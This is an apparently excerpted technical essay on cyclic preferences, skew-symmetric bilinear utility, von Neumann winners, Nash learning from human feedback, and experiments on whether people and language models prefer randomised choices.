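The Marquis de Condorcet described the standard example of a preference cycle in 1785. Suppose three people rank three colours. One ranks red first, then blue, then green. Another ranks them green, red, blue, and the third ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when we pool them.

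Developers often train language models on comparisons pooled from many people. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model that scores each response, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. No scores can reproduce a cycle, because red can't score above blue, blue above green and green above red. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most theoretical work in the field models comparisons in a way that forces them to be transitive.

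One person can also have cyclic preferences. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who thought such preferences were sometimes reasonable, gives an example with four bets. The first pays $10,000, $9,000, $8,000 or $7,000, depending on which of four equally likely states occurs. The second pays $9,000, $8,000, $7,000 or $10,000 in the same states, and the third and fourth continue the rotation. Each bet pays more than the next in three of the four states, and the fourth pays more than the first in three. Someone who always prefers the bet that pays more in most states therefore has cyclic preferences. But every bet gives each prize the same probability, so all four are the same lottery, and an agent that ranks policies only by their lotteries must be indifferent between them.

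Comparing lotteries can produce a cycle too. Suppose someone ranks the histories in the L/R environment, from best to worst, as LL, LR, RL, RR. To compare two policies, they consider one independent run of each and prefer the policy more likely to produce the better history, counting a tie as half a win.

| Policy | Lottery | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% LL, 40% RR | Beats Y 60% of the time |
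| Y | Always LR | Beats Z 60% of the time |
| Z | 40% LL, 60% RL | Beats X 52% of the time |

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) calls this kind of cycle the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. The comparison uses only the order of the histories and ignores how much better one is than another. Expected utility includes that information and can't produce a cycle.

### A utility for pairs of policies

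Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, compare language models by win rate. Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. The preference between two policies is the average of this chance over one response drawn from each:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

It is easier to work with the margin $\phi(A,B) = 2P(A \succ B) - 1$, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A win rate of 60% is a margin of 0.2. The margin has two useful properties:

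$$\phi(A,B) = -\phi(B,A), \qquad \phi(pA + (1-p)B,\; C) = p\,\phi(A,C) + (1-p)\,\phi(B,C).$$

The first property makes $\phi$ *skew-symmetric*. Together they make it *bilinear*, meaning linear in each policy separately. Fishburn built a general theory on such functions in *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982). In *skew-symmetric bilinear* (SSB) utility, an agent strictly prefers A to B exactly when $\phi(A,B) > 0$, and $\phi$ need not come from win rates. Expected utility is the special case $\phi(A,B) = u(A) - u(B)$.

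SSB utility gives up transitivity and independence but keeps several other properties:

- *Completeness* holds because $\phi(A,B)$ is always positive, negative or zero.
- *Continuity* holds because, if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, the margin of $pA + (1-p)C$ over B rises in a straight line from negative to positive as $p$ increases. At some $p$ it is zero.
- *Betweenness* holds because $\phi(A,\, pA + (1-p)B) = (1-p)\,\phi(A,B)$. If A beats B, it also beats every mixture of the two, and by the same reasoning every such mixture beats B.

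Brandl and Brandt prove that preferences have an SSB utility exactly when they satisfy three axioms. The first, a form of continuity, says that small enough changes to two lotteries never undo a strict preference between them. The second implies that if two lotteries are both preferred to a third, so are their mixtures. The third, *symmetry*, requires that in the triangle of mixtures of any three lotteries, the indifference lines are parallel or meet at a single point, which may lie outside the triangle. Fishburn justified symmetry by saying that A is preferred to B exactly as strongly as B is dispreferred to A, though he wasn't sure whether this was more than a convention. Adding transitivity to the three axioms yields the weighted utility described earlier, and adding independence as well yields expected utility.

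### A mixture that nothing beats

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent chooses A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, its margins against the three options must not be negative:

$$\text{against A: } 0.6c - 0.2b \ge 0, \qquad \text{against B: } 0.2a - 0.4c \ge 0, \qquad \text{against C: } 0.4b - 0.6a \ge 0.$$

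These conditions require $3c \ge b$, $a \ge 2c$ and $b \ge 1.5a$. Combining them gives $b \ge 1.5a \ge 3c \ge b$, so all three must be equalities. The only solution is to play A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. Against B, for example, this mixture wins 1/3 × 60% + 1/2 × 50% + 1/6 × 30% = 50% of the time.

Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A and B are the most closely matched pair, so C gets the smallest share, even though it has the largest winning margin.

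The example violates independence. A beats B, but if we mix each half and half with C, the mixture containing A wins only

$$\tfrac14\,(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.4$$

of the time. The four terms are the chances that A beats B, A beats C, C beats B, and C ties with itself. The ranking reverses whenever C makes up more than 1/6 of both mixtures.

This calculation assumes that each mixture has its own coin. If a single coin controls both mixtures, both produce C on tails, so the mixture containing A wins ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.5 = 55% of the time and the ranking stays the same. The usual argument for independence, that only the heads case matters, relies on a shared coin, which two policies that run separately don't have.

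### Why such a mixture always exists

Imagine a game in which two players each choose an option, possibly at random, and the first player's payoff is the margin over the second. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that

$$\max_w \min_u \phi(w,u) = \min_u \max_w \phi(w,u).$$

The two players are in the same position, so each can guarantee the same margin. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game equals its own negative and must be zero. Some mixture $w$ therefore satisfies $\phi(w,u) \ge 0$ against every $u$.

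*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) calls such a mixture a *von Neumann winner*. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls it a *minimax winner*, and in voting theory it is a *maximal lottery*. When both players use it, they are in a *Nash equilibrium* of the game, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The theorem also applies to policies. If the agent has full memory and the interaction has a fixed length, we can treat each deterministic policy as one option and use draw-once mixtures.

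If one option beats every other, it is the only von Neumann winner. But if every option loses to some other option, a von Neumann winner must be a random mixture of options.

The winning mixture in the example only ties with A, B and C, whereas under some quasi-concave objectives a mixture is strictly better than every policy in it. By betweenness, an SSB agent never gains by randomising between two options. It has a reason to randomise among three only because each of them loses to another.

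### Learning from comparisons

Bilinearity helps when there are too many policies to list, because the agent's best reply to a fixed opponent's policy maximises an ordinary expected utility, in which each history is worth its margin against the opponent. *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) uses a *double oracle* method, which solves the game for a small set of policies, adds the best replies to that solution, and repeats. The researchers used it to find optimal policies for a popular TV contest under several SSB utilities. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) adapts fictitious play so that the agent doesn't need a model of its environment.

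An SSB agent can't always find its best plan by working backward from the end, because the best plan for a whole problem may contain a continuation that isn't best on its own. *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) shows that finding an optimal plan is NP-hard if plans must be deterministic, but takes polynomial time if they can randomise.

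Dudík and colleagues study systems such as search engines, which can show a user results from two rankings at once and record which the user prefers. The right ranking depends on the user and the query, so they look for a von Neumann winner among policies that take both into account. Their simplest algorithm runs two copies of a learner against each other, and its time and memory grow in proportion to the number of policies. Two others need time and memory that grow only with the logarithm of that number, if they have access to a method for solving classification problems.

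Munos and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. One of their examples has three responses and three types of people. The first type prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. Each type is otherwise indifferent. If the first type makes up 31.3% of the population and the others 34.3% each, the equilibrium chooses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probability 34.3% each and $y_3$ with probability 31.3%. With the same population, a policy that maximises a fitted reward always chooses $y_1$, and would switch entirely to $y_2$ if the first type became slightly more common than the others.

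Their method, Nash-MD, trains the current model against a geometric mixture of itself and the initial model. This mixture multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities instead of averaging them. Munos and colleagues add the usual penalty for departing from the initial model and prove that the final policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, at least when the policy is stored as a table. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty makes the equilibrium unique. The penalty also changes the equilibrium. In the example with A, B and C, a penalty strong enough to keep the policy close to equal probabilities would let B and C each beat it about 53% of the time.

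Swamy and colleagues train a single agent against itself. The reward for a trajectory is its win rate against the agent's other recent trajectories, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it. When the combined preferences of three simulated groups of people formed a cycle, the method found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while a reward-model method usually settled on a single option.

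Swamy and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot with preferences under which any final position loses to positions slightly further round a circle. During training, the robot's final position kept moving around the circle, so the mixture of successive policies covered every direction on average. This matches the theory, which guarantees a good result for a draw-once mixture of all the policies from training. Swamy and colleagues say that one policy can always replace this mixture. In general, that policy needs memory, which their definition of a policy excludes, though their theoretical algorithm does use the whole history. The practical version keeps only the policy that performs best in validation, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

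Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that Nash learning produces maximal lotteries if people who are indifferent choose at random. They trained Gemma 2 2b, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons for each population:

| Simulated population | RLHF | Self-play method |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
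| The same people without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Three people whose preferences form a cycle | Always green | About 33% each |

These results show that the method can find the intended lottery in a simple case, but they don't show that people would like its answers better. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard RLHF's choice of red in the first row as a failure because a majority puts blue first. But two of the five people put blue last and nobody puts red last, so someone looking for a compromise might choose red.

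### Does a random answer please anyone?

In the example with A, B and C, most people would have preferred a different option to whichever one the draw selects. If it selects A, 80% would have preferred C; if B, 60% would have preferred A; and if C, 70% would have preferred B. Swamy and colleagues reply that no method can always please everyone, but that randomising avoids leaving a large group *consistently* unhappy. This defence is stronger for a system that answers the same people many times than for a single decision.

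Using a maximal lottery doesn't always require a random draw. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates choose among four budget proposals, and the majority preferences form a cycle. The maximal lottery gives the first two proposals a weight of 1/6 each and the third 2/3. The delegates can blend the proposals in these proportions, which allocates 25% of the money to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military. This assumes that they value blended budgets as they would the corresponding lotteries, which ignores diminishing returns.

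A von Neumann winner reflects diverse opinions only when there is a cycle or a tie. If 51% of people prefer A to B and there are no other options, it always chooses A. With an exact tie, every mixture of A and B is a von Neumann winner, including always choosing A. A penalty for departing from a varied initial model can preserve some variety in these cases, but that variety comes from the initial model, not from people's preferences.

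### Are the cycles real?

A cycle in the data may be noise. If three responses are equally good and each pairwise majority is effectively a coin toss, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. Munos and colleagues acknowledge a long debate about whether individuals have intransitive preferences, but pooling people's preferences can produce cycles either way. Dudík and colleagues report that problems in which no option beats all the others arise regularly in practice.

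Mistaking noise for a cycle needn't do much harm. If every estimated win rate is within two percentage points of the truth, no option actually beats the estimated winner more than 52% of the time. If people give the wrong answer at random 20% of the time, every margin shrinks by the same factor, so the same mixture still wins in the long run.

Noise is a bigger problem with limited data. When Swamy and colleagues randomly reversed some comparisons, their method matched the reward-model method on some simulated control tasks and did noticeably worse on others. They suggest fitting a reward model helps by averaging out the errors. A learned preference model might do the same without ruling out cycles, but they left this for future work.

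### Similar options

According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, RLHF in effect ranks responses by their average win rate against the alternatives, which is the *Borda* rule in voting theory. (Swamy and colleagues compare RLHF to choosing the *Copeland* winner, the option that beats the most others, but their formula adds up margins, which gives the Borda ranking.) In the example, B and C tie with an average of 55%, and duplicating an option decides which of them comes first. Adding an exact copy of A raises C to 63% and lowers B to 50%, while adding a copy of C raises B to 60% and lowers C to 53%.

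A von Neumann winner avoids both this problem and the extra weight that softmax gives to duplicates. A and its copies together still get probability 1/3, however many there are. But if people prefer one of two otherwise equivalent paraphrases even slightly, the winner gives the other zero probability.

Removing an option can also change how often the agent chooses the others. If C is removed, A beats B and the agent always chooses A, although it previously chose B more often than A. So the choice probabilities violate the Policy IIA condition that Pitis uses to derive softmax. The colour experiment doesn't show this because green, the colour removed, already had almost no chance of being chosen.

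### Trading in circles

The classic objection to cyclic preferences is the *money pump*. An agent that holds A will pay a small fee to exchange it for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It then holds A again but has paid three fees.

Brandl and Brandt reply that the money pump works only when the agent is offered two options at a time. An agent that can choose among all mixtures picks the von Neumann winner. It prefers no other mixture to this one, so it has no reason to trade. But this protects the agent only until the draw. If the draw gives it A, it again prefers C and will pay to switch. To avoid further trades, it has to treat the result as settled, like the mother who tosses a coin for the treat.

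## Do people and language models rank mixtures as the axioms require?

Many people do not rank mixtures as the axioms require. In experiments with real prizes, they often choose a mixture of two options over either option alone, which independence and betweenness allow only when the two options are equally good to them. But choosing one option on one occasion and the other on the next does not necessarily show a preference for mixing, because mistakes, indifference and changing tastes can also lead to it. Language models' choices are even harder to interpret, because the models usually sample their answers at random.

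### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries. The roll of a four-sided die determined how many tokens a lottery paid, and each token was worth five cents. In "hard" pairs, neither lottery was clearly better. For example, one paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the other paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the remaining two. In "easy" pairs, one lottery was clearly better. For example, one paid 85 tokens for certain, while the other paid 12, 14, 16 or 96.

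In the first part of the experiment, each question came up several times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, students answered each question three times in a row and knew this in advance. The experimenters paid for one randomly chosen round, so no student could be paid for both lotteries. A student who chose the first lottery twice and the second once had in effect chosen a mixture of the two, with weights 2/3 and 1/3.

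| Behaviour (at least once) | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Gave different answers when the repeats were far apart | 90% |
| Gave different answers three times in a row | 71% |
| Paid one token to let a coin decide | 29% |

If tastes change slowly, as moods do, students should change their answers to a repeated question only when the repeats are far apart. About 23% fitted this pattern, but 61% changed their answers both when the repeats were far apart and when they were close together. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that they can't rule out that tastes change from one click to the next.

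Carelessness is also a poor explanation. When a hard question was repeated in a row, students took a median of seven seconds over the first answer and two seconds over each repeat, which is about how long it takes to move the mouse. That speed is consistent with either carrying out a plan or clicking carelessly, but careless clicking would also have made answers to easy questions inconsistent, and very few were.

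Indifference doesn't explain much of the inconsistency either. In one pair, the better lottery was worth only half a token more on average but never paid less, and nearly everyone chose it every time. In the hard pair described above, the average difference was 7.25 tokens, yet 39% of students gave inconsistent answers when the repeats were far apart.

Paying for the coin toss is the clearest violation of independence. Someone who maximises expected utility never pays for it, even if their utility changes from day to day, because the better lottery is always worth at least as much to them as a free toss. In hard questions, 24% of students paid for the toss at least once, compared with 4% in questions where one lottery was at least as good on every face. The 4% is a rough estimate of how many students paid by mistake.

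Of the students who switched during consecutive repeats of a question, 79% said they did so deliberately, and most of these mentioned hedging or diversification. One wrote that varying answers would increase the chances of getting more tokens. But no mixture has a higher expected payoff than the better of its two lotteries, so some students may have switched deliberately because they misunderstood probability. When Agranov and Ortoleva repeated one hard question with stakes ten times higher, 13 of 26 students still switched.

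### Leaving the choice to chance

In *Flipping a Coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014) asked 69 students to choose twice between two prizes. One was a package of Starbucks and Amazon vouchers, and the other was a larger Starbucks voucher. The first choice counted with probability 60% and the second with probability 40%. Of the students, 28% chose a different prize each time.

A control group of 68 students chose only once, and 81% of them took the package. In the two-choice group, only 64% took the package as their second choice. If the cause were random errors or passing moods that affected each choice separately, the two percentages should have been about the same. Instead, the students who chose twice seem to have used the second choice to give their less preferred prize some chance. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that people do this to avoid feeling responsible for a choice that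 turns out badly.

In a second experiment, one group again made two choices, while another group chose from the four resulting options written out, two of which were lotteries. In the second group, 53% chose a lottery, but only 28% of the first group produced the same lotteries by switching. (The paper gives the group sizes as 74 and 94 but the total as 166.) The 53% is weak evidence of a preference, since random choice would give 50%. The difference between the groups is more informative. Ranking lotteries by their odds can't explain it, because both groups had the same lotteries available.

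Dwenger and colleagues also studied applications to German universities, where applicants had to submit several rankings without knowing which would decide their place. By a conservative count, 14% gave contradictory rankings that strategy couldn't explain, and at least a fifth of these applicants ended up at a university they liked less than one they could have attended. The admission rules were complicated, so mistaken beliefs might explain some of this. The published version, *Flipping a coin* (2018), adds a survey that supports the view that applicants randomised on purpose.

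People may be more willing to randomise when fairness is involved. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, describe an experiment in which people could keep €7.50 and leave another person nothing, give both €5, or flip a coin to choose between the two. About a third chose the coin, compared with only 6% when both options were goods for themselves. This fits Machina's example of the mother with one treat and two children.

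### Choosing the odds directly

In *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let 144 students set the weights of a mixture with a slider. One end of a typical slider gave a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $30, and the other gave a 65% chance of $2 and a 35% chance of $30. Halfway along, the student would get $2, $10 or $30 with probabilities of 32.5%, 45% and 22.5%. A pie chart showed these overall odds, so students didn't have to work them out.

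Across 79 such tasks, 94% of students chose a mixture at least once, and mixtures made up about 45% of all choices. Expected utility could explain the choices of only one student.

The design helps test whether students chose mixtures because they were indifferent. Each slider corresponds to a straight line in the triangle of lotteries over three prizes. Under expected utility, the indifference lines in this triangle are parallel, so a person can be indifferent along a whole slider only if it is parallel to them. But 131 of the 144 students chose mixtures on sliders that were not parallel to each other.

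The study's handling of error is less convincing. Feldman and Rehbeck counted how many of each student's choices could fit a single consistent ranking. By this measure, 141 students did better than 95% of simulated students who moved the slider at random. But someone who maximises expected utility and makes occasional mistakes would also do better than a random chooser. They note that expected utility with random errors can predict the same behaviour as a model in which people like to spread their choices. The same ambiguity appeared earlier with softmax, which can come from either random changes in value or an entropy bonus.

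Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, measured how far the behaviour extends. In one question, people could choose a fixed sum, choose an even chance of $20 or nothing, or randomise between the two. According to their overview, people on average wanted to randomise for every sum from $5.30 to $12. Under expected utility, only one sum can be exactly as good as the lottery.

### How people see the mixture

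Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability*, report widespread violations of betweenness, which requires a mixture to rank between its parts. They rule out cyclic preferences as the cause. They find that violations were less systematic when people saw a mixture presented as a lottery over lotteries rather than as a single lottery with the overall odds.

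A draw-once mixture of policies is naturally a lottery over lotteries. People who dislike such a mixture when it is described in two stages may like it when they see the probabilities of the final histories. The theory in the earlier sections treats the two descriptions as the same object.

Agranov and Ortoleva's overview also mentions early results in which people who liked randomising over gains disliked it over losses. A single quasi-concave or quasi-convex objective would describe only part of their behaviour.

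### How much of it is noise?

Researchers still disagree about why people choose mixtures. Adeney compared three explanations in an experiment: preferences that favour mixtures, options that people can't compare, and stochastic choice. Adeney attributes most mixing to stochastic choice and only a small share to the other two.

Agranov, Healy and Nielsen asked people to make the same decision 20 times, with one decision counting. Some randomised even when one option offered better odds, which most theories of a preference for mixtures can't explain. In another version, people made the decisions one after another and learned after each whether it was the one that counted. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview reports that this greatly reduced randomising when one option was clearly better, but not in other questions. So only part of the randomising looks like a mistake that people can correct.

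Noise also complicates tests of the Allais paradox, in which people prefer A to B but reverse their choice once both are mixed with a large chance of winning nothing. Mixing shrinks the difference in expected utility, so errors of the same size have more effect. Suppose a person chooses by expected utility with softmax noise and picks A over B 80% of the time. If we mix each option with a 75% chance of nothing, the difference in expected utility falls to a quarter of its original size, and the person picks the mixture with A only 59% of the time, even though their underlying preferences satisfy independence.

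Noise can even reverse a group's majority choice. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A and choose it 88% of the time, while the other 40% strongly prefer B and almost never choose A. A then gets 53% of the choices. After the same mixing, the first group chooses A 62% of the time and the second 8%, so A's total falls to 40%, even though every person maximises expected utility. An experimenter who wants to show that individuals violate independence therefore has to question each person several times.

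### Why random answers from a language model are not a preference

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it usually draws one at random. The operator can change these probabilities through a setting called *temperature*. Suppose a model asked to choose between A and B answers A 70% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, so the same model answers A about 84% of the time, and near zero it almost always answers A. Its answer frequencies therefore don't show which mixture of A and B it would rank highest, if any.

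The 70% could also reflect how often people in the training data would choose A. To test for a preference, we must offer the mixture as an option. A model that prefers a coin toss to both A and B should choose the toss over A and over B in most samples, whichever option comes first in the prompt. Adding a small cost to the toss would help rule out indifference, as it did with the students.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in their 2025 paper *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of options, some of which were lotteries, and used the answers to fit a utility for each option. If a model satisfies expected utility, a lottery's utility should equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. They reported a closer match in more capable models. All the models they tested date from early 2025 or before.

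A model's valuations can closely match expected utility on average and still violate independence. Suppose the worst outcome has utility 0, A gives utility 0.50 for certain, and B gives an 80% chance of utility 0.64 and otherwise the worst outcome. B's expected utility is 0.512, but the model values it at 0.48 and chooses A. If we mix each option with a 75% chance of the worst outcome, the expected utilities are 0.125 for A's mixture and 0.128 for B's. If the model values these mixtures correctly, it chooses B's, so its single error of 0.032 produces an Allais-type reversal.

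A direct test would therefore ask the model to choose between A and B, then between the two mixtures, sampling each choice many times. Noise pulls the answers towards 50%, so it could explain a fall from 80% to 59%, but a fall well below 50% would be evidence of a reversal. The test should also use new amounts, because a model may have learned the standard answers to Allais's original gambles.

### When the judges violate the axioms

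Developers train language models on people's comparisons of answers, so the attitudes of these judges to mixtures can affect the trained model. Suppose a judge wants a model to give answer A two-thirds of the time and answer B one-third, and chooses between them in the same proportions. The standard reward model treats this split as a difference in quality and scores A higher than B by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so a policy that only maximises this reward always gives A.

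If training penalizes the policy for departing from a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the outcome depends on the penalty's strength. In the earlier notation, where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty, $\beta = 1$ reproduces the judge's proportions. With $\beta = 10$, the penalty is ten times weaker and the policy gives A 99.9% of the time. So the judge gets the desired mixture only if the developer happens to choose the right $\beta$.

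Comparing policies by win rate, as Munos and colleagues do, doesn't solve this either. With only these two answers, the von Neumann winner is always A as well. Judges see one response from each policy at a time, so the win rate is an average over single responses and can't reflect a preference for variety across many responses. Judges would have to compare whole batches to express that preference.

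Allais-type violations enter the data when the responses themselves involve risk. Judges may prefer a safe plan to a risky one when the safe plan is certain to succeed, but prefer the risky one when both depend on an unlikely first step. The fitted reward then depends on which situations the developer showed the judges.

It is uncertain how far the experiments apply to such judges, because most participants were students choosing prizes for themselves, not rating text for a company. None of the experiments asked people to rank mixtures of policies that act over several steps. Such an experiment would have to show draw-once and per-step mixtures separately. In the L/R environment, for example, a judge could compare twenty episodes where one coin flip at the start picks "always L" or "always R" against twenty where a new flip picks each action.
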